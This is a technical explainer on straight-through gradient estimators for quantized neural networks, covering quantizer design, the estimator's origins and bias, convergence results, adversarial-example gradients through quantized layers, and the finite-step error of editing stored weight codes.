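# Straight-through gradients for attacking and editing quantized neural networks

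## How quantization removes the gradient and how the straight-through estimator replaces it

Quantization means storing or computing the numbers in a neural network with a small set of allowed values. A network consists of layers of multiplications and additions. Its adjustable numbers are called weights, and the intermediate results passed from one layer to the next are called activations. During training, each weight or activation usually takes 16 or 32 bits. According to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), moving from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

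Rounding makes it harder to train a network further, edit it, or find inputs that fool it. Most methods for these tasks rely on a gradient, a list of derivatives giving the rate at which the loss (a single number for how wrong the output is) changes with each weight or input. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing the gradient, uses the chain rule to multiply the derivatives of successive operations, working backwards from the loss. The derivative of rounding is zero wherever it is defined, so any product that includes it is also zero. The straight-through estimator (STE) is the usual workaround. It rounds as normal when the network runs, but treats the rounding as absent when backpropagation computes derivatives.

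### Codes, scales and clipping

The most common quantizer spaces the allowed values evenly. The distance between neighbours is the scale, *s*. To quantize a weight *w*, the quantizer divides by the scale, rounds to the nearest integer, and clamps the result, meaning that it replaces any integer beyond the permitted limits with the nearest limit. The resulting integer is the code, *k*, and multiplying it by the scale gives the dequantized weight, ŵ. With *b* bits per weight:

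$$k = \mathrm{clamp}\left(\mathrm{round}(w/s),\; -2^{b-1},\; 2^{b-1}-1\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,k$$

With 4 bits, the codes are integers from −8 to 7. Dividing a weight of 0.34 by a scale of 0.1 gives 3.4, which rounds to the code 3. Multiplying 3 by the scale gives a dequantized weight of 0.3. The model file stores the code and one scale shared by a whole block of weights, so the original 0.34 is lost unless someone saved it elsewhere.

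The error here is 0.04. Rounding alone can never cause an error of more than half a step, or 0.05 at this scale, but *OneComp* (2026), a paper on compressing generative models, points out that clipping can cause a larger one. For example, a weight of 0.92 rounds to 9, is clamped to 7, and comes back as 0.7, an error of 0.22. Doubling the scale to 0.2 would bring it back as 1.0, reducing the error to 0.08, but the 0.34 would come back as 0.4, increasing its error to 0.06. Choosing the scale therefore means trading clipping error against rounding error.

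Some quantizers add an integer offset, the zero-point, so that the grid need not be symmetric about zero. Nagel and colleagues recommend this for activations and the symmetric version for weights. Other quantizers, such as the one in *Beyond Shadow Weights* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), drop the most negative code, which leaves −7 to 7 at 4 bits. A scale may apply to a whole weight matrix, one output channel, or a smaller group of weights, and this choice can greatly affect accuracy. When Nagel and colleagues quantized the object detector EfficientDet-D1 to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, its mean average precision fell from 40.08 to 0.31 with one scale per matrix, but only to 35.08 with one scale per channel.

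### What gets rounded, and when

Weight-only quantization leaves the activations as ordinary floating-point numbers. Quantizing both allows the hardware to multiply integers, since the two scales factor out of every sum:

$$\sum_i (s_w k_i)(s_x m_i) = s_w s_x \sum_i k_i m_i$$

Here the *m*ᵢ are the codes of the activations, with their own scale. Engineers abbreviate the choice by bit-widths, so W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The timing of the rounding matters for gradients. A finished model's weights were rounded once, before anyone ran the network, but its activations are rounded anew for every input, during the calculation that backpropagation has to differentiate.

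There are also two ways to produce a quantized model. Post-training quantization (PTQ) takes a finished full-precision model and rounds it, with little or no data and no retraining on its task. At 8 bits, this often loses almost no accuracy. In tests by Nagel and colleagues, the image classifier ResNet18 went from 69.68% to 69.60% on the ImageNet benchmark. Rounding every weight to the nearest value is not always best, though. In another comparison in the same paper, nearest rounding left ResNet18 at 23.99%, while AdaRound, which chooses whether to round each weight up or down to preserve each layer's output, reached 68.60%.

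Quantization-aware training (QAT) builds the rounding into training. It keeps a full-precision copy of every weight, called the latent weight (or "shadow weight" in some papers), and rounds that copy for every forward pass, or run of the network from input to loss. This takes longer and usually needs labelled data, but it gives better models at low bit-widths. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (Yang and Aamodt, 2025) divides QAT into fine-tuning, which starts from a finished full-precision model, and pre-training, which starts from random weights.

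### Where the gradient disappears

Suppose QAT keeps 0.34 as a latent weight. Every latent value between 0.25 and 0.35 gives the same dequantized weight, 0.3. At 0.35 the output jumps to 0.4 and stays there until 0.45. The graph is a staircase: its slope is zero on each tread, and at each edge no slope exists. Backpropagation therefore computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{w}} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{w}}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{w}} \cdot 0 = 0$$

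Suppose the first factor, the derivative of the loss *L* with respect to the dequantized weight, is 2. Lowering that weight slightly from 0.3 would then lower the loss. But backpropagation multiplies this derivative by the quantizer's derivative, which is zero, so the gradient for the latent weight is also zero. Gradient descent moves each weight a small distance against its gradient, so it never moves the latent weight from 0.34.

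The zero derivative is correct, since changing 0.34 to 0.341 leaves the code unchanged. But the code becomes 4 at 0.35, only 0.01 away, and the exact derivative doesn't reflect this because it describes only infinitesimal changes.

Quantizing activations removes more of the gradient. It puts a staircase function at each quantized layer, between the loss and everything before that layer, so the exact gradient is zero for the earlier weights and for the input. The extreme case is a binary network, where the staircase is the sign function, which has a single step and turns every value into +1 or −1.

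### The straight-through rule

The STE replaces the derivative of rounding with 1, in the backward pass only. The clamp needs no such help, since it has a usable derivative of its own: 1 inside the range and 0 outside. Keeping it gives the clipped STE, which Nagel and colleagues write as

$$\frac{\partial \hat{w}}{\partial w} \approx \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q_{\min} \le w \le q_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

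where the limits are the smallest and largest representable values, −0.8 and 0.7 in the running example. The unclipped version uses 1 everywhere. In pseudocode, for 4-bit weights:

```
forward(w, s):
    k = clamp(round(w / s), -8, 7)
    return s * k

backward(g, w, s):            # g = gradient at the dequantized weight
    if -8*s <= w <= 7*s:
        return g              # treat rounding as the identity
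    return 0                  # clipped: no gradient outside the range
```

The latent weight of 0.34 now receives the gradient 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, each update lowers it by 0.02, so the first four updates take it to 0.32, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26. The quantized network does not change during these updates, so the gradient stays at 2 if the data and the other weights stay fixed. The fifth update takes the latent weight to 0.24, the code drops from 3 to 2, and the dequantized weight falls by 0.1.

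The straight-through estimator needs no custom backward function in automatic differentiation libraries. *Higher-order derivatives*, a page in the documentation of JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, writes the estimator as *x* − stop(*x*) + stop(round(*x*)), where stop marks a quantity as a constant for backpropagation. In the forward pass, the first two terms cancel and leave the rounded value. In the backward pass, only the first *x* has a nonzero derivative, which is 1. For an input of 3.2, plain rounding and the straight-through version both return 3.0, but the gradient is 0.0 for plain rounding and 1.0 for the straight-through version.

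### Where the rule came from

The straight-through estimator was first developed for random neurons, not for compression. Geoffrey Hinton described a similar method in his 2012 online course, in the lecture *Using noise as a regularizer*. In the forward pass, each unit computes a probability *p*, then outputs 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The backward pass uses *p* itself, as if no random choice had occurred. Hinton says that this "isn't exactly correct" but is close if each unit contributes only a little to the layer above. He reports that the network trains more slowly and fits the training set worse, but does significantly better on the test set.

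The name "straight-through estimator" comes from *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013). Bengio and colleagues credit Hinton's lecture 15b, but in the slides for *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, the random binary units appear in lecture 15d, on semantic hashing, and without a backward rule. The backward pass in Hinton's noise lecture still runs through the smooth curve that produces *p*, so it multiplies the gradient by the curve's slope. Bengio and colleagues tried the estimator with and without the slope, and copying the gradient unchanged worked better.

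They called the result "clearly a biased estimator" of the gradient of the loss averaged over the random choices. It has the right sign with a single layer of such neurons, but they could not guarantee this for several layers. They tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST, using a small network in which random on-off units select which of 2,000 hidden units to use. The STE reached a test error of 1.39%, against 1.89% for random binary units trained with an unbiased estimator and 1.60% for the best conventional baseline. Its lead over that baseline is 21 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

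*Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) and its longer successor, *Quantized Neural Networks* (Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues, 2016), applied the straight-through estimator to networks with binary weights and activations, in most uses replacing the random choice with the sign function. They let the gradient through only where the input to the sign function lies between −1 and 1. Hubara and colleagues found that performance was significantly worse without this cutoff. They also clip the latent weights to that interval after each update, because the weights would otherwise grow very large with no effect on the binary weights.

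Their cutoff rule is the exact derivative of a different function, the "hard tanh", which rises in a straight line from −1 to 1 and is flat on both sides. A function used in place of the missing derivative is called a surrogate derivative. Many exist, and Yang and Aamodt list the slopes of tanh and of several smoothed versions of rounding. They describe the STE as still the most popular method for QAT, and *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses the hard cutoff of 2016 unchanged.

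### Three things to change: the input, the stored codes, the latent weights

"Using the straight-through gradient" can refer to three different operations, which differ in what the gradient is used to change and in whether computing it requires ignoring any rounding. In all three, the user normally simulates the quantized network with floating-point numbers that lie on the quantization grid, because differentiation software works with floating-point numbers.

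An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel an image changes the pixels and leaves the weights fixed. The forward pass uses the dequantized weights, plus rounded activations if the network has them, and the attacker applies the gradient to the image. If only the weights are quantized, backpropagation returns the true gradient without an estimator, because the weights are constants and no rounding lies between the pixels and the loss. If the activations are also quantized, the exact gradient is zero and the attacker needs a surrogate derivative at every activation quantizer. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, therefore test binary networks with and without quantized activations separately.

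They use two standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which they credit to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, takes one step of the largest permitted size ε:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell(w; x, y)\right)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label and ℓ the loss. The step has a plus sign because the attacker wants the loss to rise. Projected gradient descent (PGD), credited to Madry and colleagues, takes many smaller steps of size η and after each one applies a projection *P*, which pulls the image back to within ε of the original:

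$$x_{t+1} = P\left(x_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell(w; x_t, y)\right)\right)$$

Gupta and Ajanthan allow each pixel to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, in 20 steps of 2. A second form of PGD limits the total Euclidean distance and uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. In the sign versions, the size of the gradient doesn't matter unless it is exactly zero, in which case the sign is also zero and the pixel doesn't change.

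Someone who has only the compressed model has codes and scales but no latent weights. The forward pass uses the dequantized weights, and with weight-only quantization the gradient at those weights is again exact. However, a weight at 0.3 can move only to 0.2 or 0.4 in one step. Lowering it by 0.02, as in the training example, gives 0.28, which rounds back to 0.3, so the next update starts from the same place. The user has to change the code by a whole step. For one step down, a gradient of 2 predicts a change in the loss of 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2, but the actual change may differ because the gradient describes the loss only very close to 0.3. QAR, the training method of Xu and colleagues, updates codes directly and prioritizes weights with stronger gradient signals. In their experiments on two small language models, it needed up to 26.3% less peak memory than QAT because it keeps no latent copy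 of the weights.

**The latent weights.** In QAT the forward pass uses the rounded weights, and the optimizer applies the gradient to the unrounded ones. Writing *Q* for the quantizer, *f* for the loss as a function of the weights and η for the learning rate, Xu and colleagues give a step whose simplest form is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla f\left(Q(w_t)\right)$$

Training computes the gradient at the quantized weight, 0.3 in the example, but applies it to the latent weight, 0.34. Small updates add up in the latent weight until it crosses a quantization boundary, which is why Hubara and colleagues keep it at high precision even when the network is binary. After training, the user stores the quantized codes and discards the latent weights.

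## What the straight-through gradient measures and what its bias means

Bengio and colleagues called the straight-through estimator biased, and most later authors have done the same. Whether that description is accurate depends on which function someone wants to differentiate.

### What backpropagation computes in each case

With quantized weights and ordinary activations, the gradients for the dequantized weights and the input are exact, so no estimator is needed. Editing the stored codes still introduces finite-step error, the gap between the predicted and actual change in the loss when a code moves by a whole step.

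With latent weights, training applies that same gradient to the unrounded copy, although the true gradient of the rounded loss, L(Q(w)), is zero almost everywhere. The applied gradient therefore depends only on the code. For example, latent weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both round to 0.3 and receive the same gradient, even though 0.26 is only 0.01 above the rounding boundary at 0.25 and 0.34 is 0.09 above it.

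Quantized activations are harder, because backpropagation has to pass through a rounding step at every layer. Let layer *k* multiply its input by a matrix *W*ₖ and round the result, and let *h* be the output of the last of *K* such layers. The gradient for the network's input is then

$$g = W_1^\top D_1\, W_2^\top D_2 \cdots W_K^\top D_K\, \nabla_h L$$

where each *D*ₖ is a diagonal matrix of derivatives of rounding. The true *D*ₖ are all zero. The STE fills them with surrogate derivatives, while the values at which it evaluates everything still come from the rounded forward pass. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, call the result a "coarse gradient" and point out that it is generally not the gradient of any function.

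The loss round(*a*) · round(*b*) shows how that can happen. Its STE derivative is round(*b*) with respect to *a* and round(*a*) with respect to *b*. We can add up the changes in loss that these derivatives predict around a small rectangle, from (*a*, *b*) = (0.4, 0) to (0.6, 0), (0.6, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2) and back to the start. On the second side, *b* rises by 0.2 while round(*a*) is 1, so the predicted change is 0.2. On the other three sides it is zero, so the total is 0.2. If the STE values were the gradient of some function, smooth or not, the total would have to be zero, because the path ends where it began.

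The same thing happens if *a* and *b* are two latent weights. Activations also add a long product, in which the substitution at one layer multiplies the substitutions at all the others. In either case, the usual proofs that gradient descent converges don't apply, because they assume the algorithm follows the gradient of some function.

### Bias relative to what?

The bias of an estimator is the difference between its average value and a target, so it depends on which target we choose. The exact derivative of the rounded loss is useless as a target because it is zero almost everywhere. With that target, the bias would equal the whole straight-through gradient, and an estimator that always returned zero would have no error.

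The straight-through estimator for latent weights equals ∇L(ŵ), the gradient at the dequantized weights, so it has no bias as an estimate of that gradient. But ∇L(ŵ) describes a network whose weights can take any value, while someone training a quantized network wants to know about one whose weights are limited to the quantized values.

Most authors who discuss bias therefore have a smoothed loss in mind, as Yang and Aamodt do:

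$$L_{\mathrm{smooth}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\,L(Q(w + \varepsilon u))\,\right]$$

Here *u* is random noise, ε sets its size, and 𝔼 denotes the average over the noise. Each noisy copy of the weights is still rounded, but as *w* moves toward a rounding boundary, a growing share of the copies falls on the far side, so the average changes gradually and has a useful slope. This smoothed loss is the most natural target for latent weights, though different noise gives a different smoothed loss, and so a different bias.

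Averaging over data can also smooth the loss. Yin and colleagues compare their coarse gradient with the gradient of the population loss, which is the average over all possible inputs. For a single input, the loss of a network with binary activations is a staircase in the weights. The steps lie in different places for different inputs, so averaging the loss over a continuous distribution of inputs gives a smooth function. The population gradient is therefore nonzero, even though the average of the derivatives for individual inputs is zero.

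Finally, someone changing a weight usually wants to know how much the step will actually change the loss. No gradient can match that change for steps of every size, because a tiny step in a latent weight usually changes nothing, while a slightly larger one can change the code.

### Surrogate derivatives as averages over noise

The smoothed loss also explains where many surrogate derivatives come from. If you add noise to a number, round it, and average the result over the noise, the average is a smooth or at least continuous function of the original number, and its slope is a surrogate derivative.

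Suppose the noise added before the sign function is uniform between −1 and 1. If the input is 0.4, the sum is positive whenever the noise exceeds −0.4, which happens 70% of the time. The average output is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the same as the input. For inputs beyond ±1, the noise can't flip the sign, so the average stays at ±1. This averaged function is the hard tanh, and its slope is the cutoff rule that Hubara and colleagues used. The plain STE is also the slope of an averaged function, in this case rounding with uniform noise between −½ and ½. With this noise, 3.4 rounds to 4 in 40% of cases and to 3 in the rest, which averages to 3.4. The averaged function is therefore the identity, which has a slope of 1 everywhere. In units of weights, the noise covers half a quantization step on either side.

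Yang and Aamodt derive the first four rows of this table. The last row comes from *Training Quantised Neural Networks with STE Variants*, where Spallanzani, Leonardi and Benini prove the general statement for any staircase function and a broad class of noise distributions.

| Curve whose slope is the surrogate | Operation | Noise that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | round | uniform, −½ to ½ |
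| Hard tanh | sign | uniform, −1 to 1 |
| tanh | sign | logistic, scale ½ |
| ApproxSign (two pieces of parabola) | sign | triangular, −1 to 1 |
| Clipped ReLU (0, then a ramp, then 1) | step from 0 to 1 | threshold uniform between 0 and 1 |

Spallanzani and colleagues describe the STE as using one random function in two ways. The forward pass takes the function's most likely output, and the backward pass differentiates its average output. When the noise has a single peak at zero, the most likely output is the same as ordinary rounding.

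A surrogate derivative for a step from 0 to 1 corresponds to a noise distribution only if it is a probability density, so the area under it must be 1. A derivative of 1 for all positive inputs, which is the slope of the ReLU function max(*x*, 0), has infinite area and so doesn't correspond to any noise distribution. Replacing a sign function with the identity has the same problem. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers use "straight-through" both for this crude constant slope and for an estimator derived from a model of random binary neurons. If the surrogate curve is the cumulative distribution function of some noise, we can regard the resulting gradient as an approximation to the true gradient of a noisy network, even if the curve was chosen by trial and error.

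The exact form of the noise seems to matter little in practice, though this evidence comes from one small network and one dataset. Spallanzani and colleagues trained an eight-layer network with three-valued weights and activations on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. With ordinary rounding in the forward pass, the network reached about 86% accuracy whether the noise behind the surrogate was uniform, triangular, normal or logistic. When they drew the forward values at random, accuracy was about 82%, and uniform noise did slightly worse than the rest.

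### Smoothing each operation is not smoothing the loss

The STE does not give the gradient of the smoothed loss, because the noise average applies to each rounding operation separately, while the smoothed loss averages the final result. Yang and Aamodt identify this as the only remaining difference once the noise itself matches.

The simplest case has one number and the loss *f*(*x*) = round(*x*)². Add uniform noise between −½ and ½. For *x* between 0 and 1, the noisy value rounds to 1 with probability *x* and to 0 otherwise, so

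$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{round}(x+u)^2\right] = x \cdot 1^2 + (1-x)\cdot 0^2 = x$$

The smoothed loss has a slope of 1 everywhere in this interval. The STE instead differentiates the square at the rounded value, which gives 2 · round(*x*). One could also smooth the rounding in both passes by replacing round(*x*) with its average, *x*, and then differentiate *x*².

| | *x* = 0.3 | *x* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
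| True derivative of round(*x*)² | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of the smoothed loss | 1 | 1 |
| Slope after smoothing only the rounding, 2*x* | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| STE, 2 · round(*x*) | 0 | 2 |

The STE is too small by 1 at 0.3 and too large by 1 at 0.6. It is 0 on half of the interval from 0 to 1 and 2 on the other half, so its average is 1 and the errors cancel. If training leaves many latent weights spread evenly between two codes, their errors can offset each other in the same way. But a single weight at 0.3 gets no signal, and nothing offsets its error.

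The cancellation also depends on the loss being quadratic. If *g* is the loss as a function of the code, the slope of the smoothed loss between codes *k* and *k* + 1 is the actual difference *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*). The STE gives *g*′(*k*) in the lower half of the interval and *g*′(*k* + 1) in the upper half. The average of these two slopes equals the difference when *g* is quadratic, but generally not when *g* is, for example, cubic.

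So the bias comes from using a derivative where a difference belongs. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) makes this precise for networks of random units with outputs of ±1. The exact gradient of the average loss involves the change in the loss when one unit flips. For the last layer, replacing that change with a linear estimate gives

$$L(h) - L(h_{\text{flipped}}) \;\approx\; 2 h_i\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}$$

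where *h*ᵢ is the output of unit *i*. In earlier layers, a flip changes the probabilities of the units above, and a second linear estimate replaces the change in probability with the noise density times the change in the unit's input. With both replacements, the straight-through estimator comes out, provided that each unit's input is linear in every single output below it and the loss is differentiable. The second replacement is accurate when one flip moves the inputs above by much less than the width of the noise. That fits Hinton's remark that his method is close if each unit contributes only a little to the layer above.

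This bias is accepted because the STE needs only one forward and one backward pass. Calculating the average loss instead takes too much compute to be practical for training several layers, according to *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024), which studies networks whose units send all-or-nothing pulses. Intermediate options also exist. In *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators*, Hooper and Shekhovtsov (2026) define a family of estimators built on an approximate chain rule and look for the member with the least variance under explicit limits on bias.

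Smoothing layer by layer gets more complicated if the noise is to shrink during training until only the rounded network remains. Suppose an early layer is still soft and outputs 0.99 where the quantized layer outputs 1. If the next layer already has a sharp step at exactly 1, it outputs 0 instead of 1, so an error of 0.01 becomes an error of 1. Spallanzani and colleagues prove that the softened network approaches the quantized one if the smoothing vanishes fast enough in the layers nearer the input. In their CIFAR-10 runs, schedules that left the early layers noisy for too long did worst. Their theorem is only about outputs, and they state that it can't explain why the gradients agree with those of the population loss.

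### Gradients that point the wrong way

In the squared example the STE was too small or too large but never had the wrong sign. Yang and Aamodt give a case where it does. Let the loss be *g*(round(θ)) with

$$g(\psi) = \psi^3 - \psi/4$$

At the codes −1, 0, 1 and 2, this loss is −0.75, 0, 0.75 and 7.5. It never falls as θ grows, so a good estimator should always push θ down. The STE gives 3 · round(θ)² − ¼, which is −0.25 whenever θ rounds to 0, so gradient descent pushes θ up from there until it passes 0.5. The code then becomes 1, the gradient jumps to 2.75, and θ falls back.

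With a learning rate of 0.1, a run that starts at 0.24 takes eleven steps of 0.025 up to 0.515, then one step of 0.275 back to 0.24, and repeats this cycle forever. It never reaches the code −1, where the loss is lower. A learning rate of 0.5 would turn the same downward step into a jump from 0.515 to −0.86, taking θ out of the cycle. Yang and Aamodt say that momentum, which carries over part of each previous update, can also help but isn't guaranteed to.

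The gradient of −0.25 is the correct slope of *g* at 0. If θ didn't have to be an integer, raising it slightly would lower the loss, because *g* has a shallow dip near 0.29. But no code lies in that dip, so the gradient is wrong for the quantized network, though correct for the ordinary one. Someone editing stored codes would make the same mistake if they used the exact gradient at 0.

Using a different surrogate doesn't help either. Soft rounding replaces the staircase with a smooth curve, which multiplies −0.25 by a positive slope, so the result is still negative. The smoothed loss, by contrast, has a slope of 0.75 everywhere between −1 and 1, because that is the difference in loss between neighbouring codes.

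Yang and Aamodt call such cases occasional flaws and suspect that they also occur in deep networks, where both the loss and its rounded version are more complicated. The example proves that wrong signs are possible but doesn't show how common they are. The good results of STE training suggest that they don't usually dominate.

### When the direction is provably downhill

To lower a loss, an update need not equal the gradient. It is enough that it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the negative gradient and that the step is small. Yin and colleagues were the first to prove something of this kind for multi-layer networks with quantized activations, under strong assumptions. Their network cuts an input into *m* patches, multiplies each patch **z**ᵢ by the same weights *w*, outputs 1 for each positive result and 0 otherwise, and adds these outputs with trainable weights *v*:

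$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i\, \mathbf{1}\{\mathbf{z}_i^\top w > 0\}$$

The weights stay at full precision. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, the labels come from a network of the same form with unknown weights *v*\* and *w*\*, and the training set is infinite. With θ now denoting the angle between *w* and *w*\*, the inner product of the average coarse gradient with the population gradient for *w* is

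$$c\,\frac{\sin\theta}{(2\pi)^{3/2}\,\|w\|}\,(v^\top v^*)^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

where *c* is ½ if the surrogate is the slope of the ReLU and 1 if it is the slope of the identity. The clipped ReLU has a similar formula. None of the three points uphill on average, and by this measure the identity looks best.

Yet the theorem favours the ReLU and clipped ReLU. With either, if the learning rate is small enough and *w* stays away from zero, the population loss falls at every step and the weights converge to a minimum or a saddle point. With the identity, this fails near certain local minima (for *m* > 1, if the entries of *v*\* don't add up to zero). A step lowers the loss in proportion to the inner product of the coarse and true gradients, but the curvature of the loss can raise it in proportion to the squared length of the step. Near those minima, the inner product shrinks to zero while the coarse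 gradient for the identity keeps a fixed length, so the loss starts to rise again. Convergence therefore requires the coarse gradient to vanish where the true gradient does, as well as to correlate positively with it.

Yin and colleagues tested the three surrogates on real images, again with full-precision weights and quantized activations. Validation accuracy was as follows:

| Network and dataset | Activation bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
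|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 2 | 98.49% | 99.24% | 99.23% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 86.58% | 88.69% | 90.92% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 46.52% | 48.05% | 88.39% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 54.16% | 86.59% | 91.24% |

The quantizer in these tests is flat below zero and above its top level, and only the clipped ReLU is also flat in both places. The last column is therefore the clipped STE for activations, and the gap is large in the deepest network. Yin and colleagues took the two good 4-bit solutions for ResNet-20 and continued training with the identity STE at a learning rate of only 0.00001. The loss rose within 20 epochs, and after 200 more epochs at the normal rate, the network was much worse.

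They explain this by the theorem, but it applies only loosely. The minima in the theorem are bad ones, where *w* points exactly away from *w*\*, so failing to settle there does little harm. At the correct solution every error is zero, and the coarse gradient contains the error as a factor, so it vanishes there for any surrogate. A real network has some error left at its best weights, so the choice of surrogate determines whether training stays there. This plausibly explains the ResNet result, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

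An infinite training set is the other unrealistic assumption. Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, remove it, and also make the weights binary, so that training needs a ReLU surrogate for the activations and the identity for the weights. They keep the Gaussian inputs and take *v* as known. For *n* weights and *N* training examples, they show that with high probability the straight-through gradient is close to

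$$\frac{\|v\|^2}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(w - w^*)$$

with an error of order √(*n*/*N*) in each entry. So the negative gradient points almost straight at the right answer. Each entry of *w* is ±1/√*n*, so this pull has a size of order 1/√*n* wherever a sign is wrong. It outweighs the error once *N* is larger than some constant times *n*². The average of the binary weights over the course of training then has the right signs.

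Jeong and colleagues' guarantee for the current weights, rather than their average, requires on the order of *n*⁴ examples. With *n* = 100, that is 100 million instead of 10,000, up to constants. They prove only that the weights repeatedly reach the exact solution. If the labels contain noise, the weights also repeatedly leave it, with a probability of roughly one half or more over the draw of the data. The leftover error is again the cause. Even at the correct weights, label noise makes the gradient nonzero, so the latent weights drift until a sign flips. Their experiments show that the guarantees fail for general non-Gaussian data, and that normalizing the data can restore good performance.

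In linear regression, the drift has an even simpler form. Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, round both the weights and the inputs, use each Gaussian example once, and let the number of weights grow without limit. Without regularization, a latent weight *w* whose true value is *w*\* moves on average at the rate

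$$\eta\left(\kappa\, w^* - \sigma^2\, Q(w)\right)$$

where κ and σ² are constants that depend on how the inputs are rounded. This is proportional to the negative gradient of the expected error at the dequantized weight, so the estimator has no bias against that target. But *Q*(*w*) can only take the allowed values. Unless one of them happens to equal κ*w*\*/σ², the drift never reaches zero, and the latent weight moves up on one side of a boundary and down on the other. The full equations, which include random fluctuations, predict a long plateau and then a sharp drop in the error. How long the plateau lasts depends on the range of the quantizer.

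The newest result needs neither Gaussian inputs nor a network that generated the labels. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, studies a classifier with binary activations, fixed output weights of equal size, first-layer weights that start at zero, and the identity as surrogate. The labels *y* are ±1, and the loss is the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is on the right side by a set margin. If the network is wide enough, every correctly classified example clears that margin. All the first-layer weights then remain multiples of a single vector *u*, and each training example *x* changes it by

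$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\, y\, x \quad \text{if } \; y\,u^\top x \le 0$$

and otherwise leaves it alone. This is the perceptron, the learning rule that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s and to which Yin and colleagues trace the whole straight-through idea. It is also exact subgradient descent (gradient descent for functions with kinks) on the convex loss max(0, −*y* *u*ᵀ*x*). So in this case the straight-through gradient does belong to a function, but a different one from the network's own loss, as Ying stresses.

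Because the loss is convex, Ying can bound how much the learned weights move when one training example changes, and from that the gap between training and test performance on this loss. With *n* examples and *n*² updates, the excess loss falls as 1/√*n*. Ying notes that this result doesn't imply good classification. On its own it is weak evidence of accuracy, because the starting point *u* = 0 already has a convex loss of zero.

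A second bound limits the expected error. If inputs have length at most *R* and a linear boundary separates the classes by a margin γ, then after one pass through *n* examples, a classifier picked at random from those produced during the pass has an expected error of at most *R*²/(γ²*n*). For *R* = 1, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, that is 1%. The bound doesn't automatically hold for the final classifier.

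The identity does well here but badly in the analysis by Yin and colleagues because the problems differ. Under Ying's conditions, a correct classification makes the gradient zero, so no leftover error can push the weights away from a solution. However, the network can then only act as a linear classifier, because its output always has the sign of *u*ᵀ*x*. All of these proofs concern training networks with at most two layers, and none covers the long product of surrogate derivatives that an attacker needs to carry the gradient back to the input pixels of a deep network with quantized activations.

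## Changing stored weights: whole steps, scales and bits

None of those proofs helps someone who edits the stored codes of a finished model. With ordinary activations the gradient is exact, but the error from taking a finite step can be large enough that the loss rises when the gradient implies it should fall. The gradient also measures the change in loss per unit of weight, while the user changes codes, scales or single bits. Changing a code by one step can be a tiny change for one weight and a huge change for another.

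### When a whole step overshoots

Suppose a single weight has the loss *f*(*w*) = 2(*w* − 0.7)² and a scale of 1, so it can take only integer values. At *w* = 1 the loss is 0.18 and the slope is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The gradient therefore predicts that a step down to 0, the next allowed value, will change the loss by −1.2. The loss actually rises by 0.8, to 0.98, because the step passes the minimum at 0.7 and ends farther from it than it began.

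The finite-step error here is 2.0. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on such errors, which for one weight takes only a line to derive. Let *q* be the current value, *s* the scale and *g* the slope at *q*, and suppose that *g* is positive. Let *L* be the largest curvature, meaning that the slope changes by at most *L* per unit of weight. After the weight has moved down by a distance *t*, the slope is still at least *g* − *Lt*. Adding up the slope over the whole step gives

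$$f(q-s) - f(q) = -\int_0^s f'(q-t)\,dt \;\le\; -\int_0^s (g - Lt)\,dt = -s\,g + \tfrac{1}{2} L s^2$$

The same argument works for a negative slope and a step up. The loss is therefore sure to fall if

$$|g| > \tfrac{1}{2} L s$$

or in words, if the size of the gradient exceeds half the curvature times the step. In the example, the curvature is 4 and the step is 1, so the gradient would have to exceed 2, and it is only 1.2. Finer grids change the outcome, as the same weight shows when it starts from 1 and moves down by one step:

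| Step | Gradient needed | Predicted change | Actual change | Finite-step error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.2 | +0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.175 | 0.125 |

Halving the step while keeping the same range takes one more bit per weight. It halves the change the gradient predicts but divides the error in that prediction by four, so the gradient's predictions are much more accurate at 8 bits than at 2 or 3.

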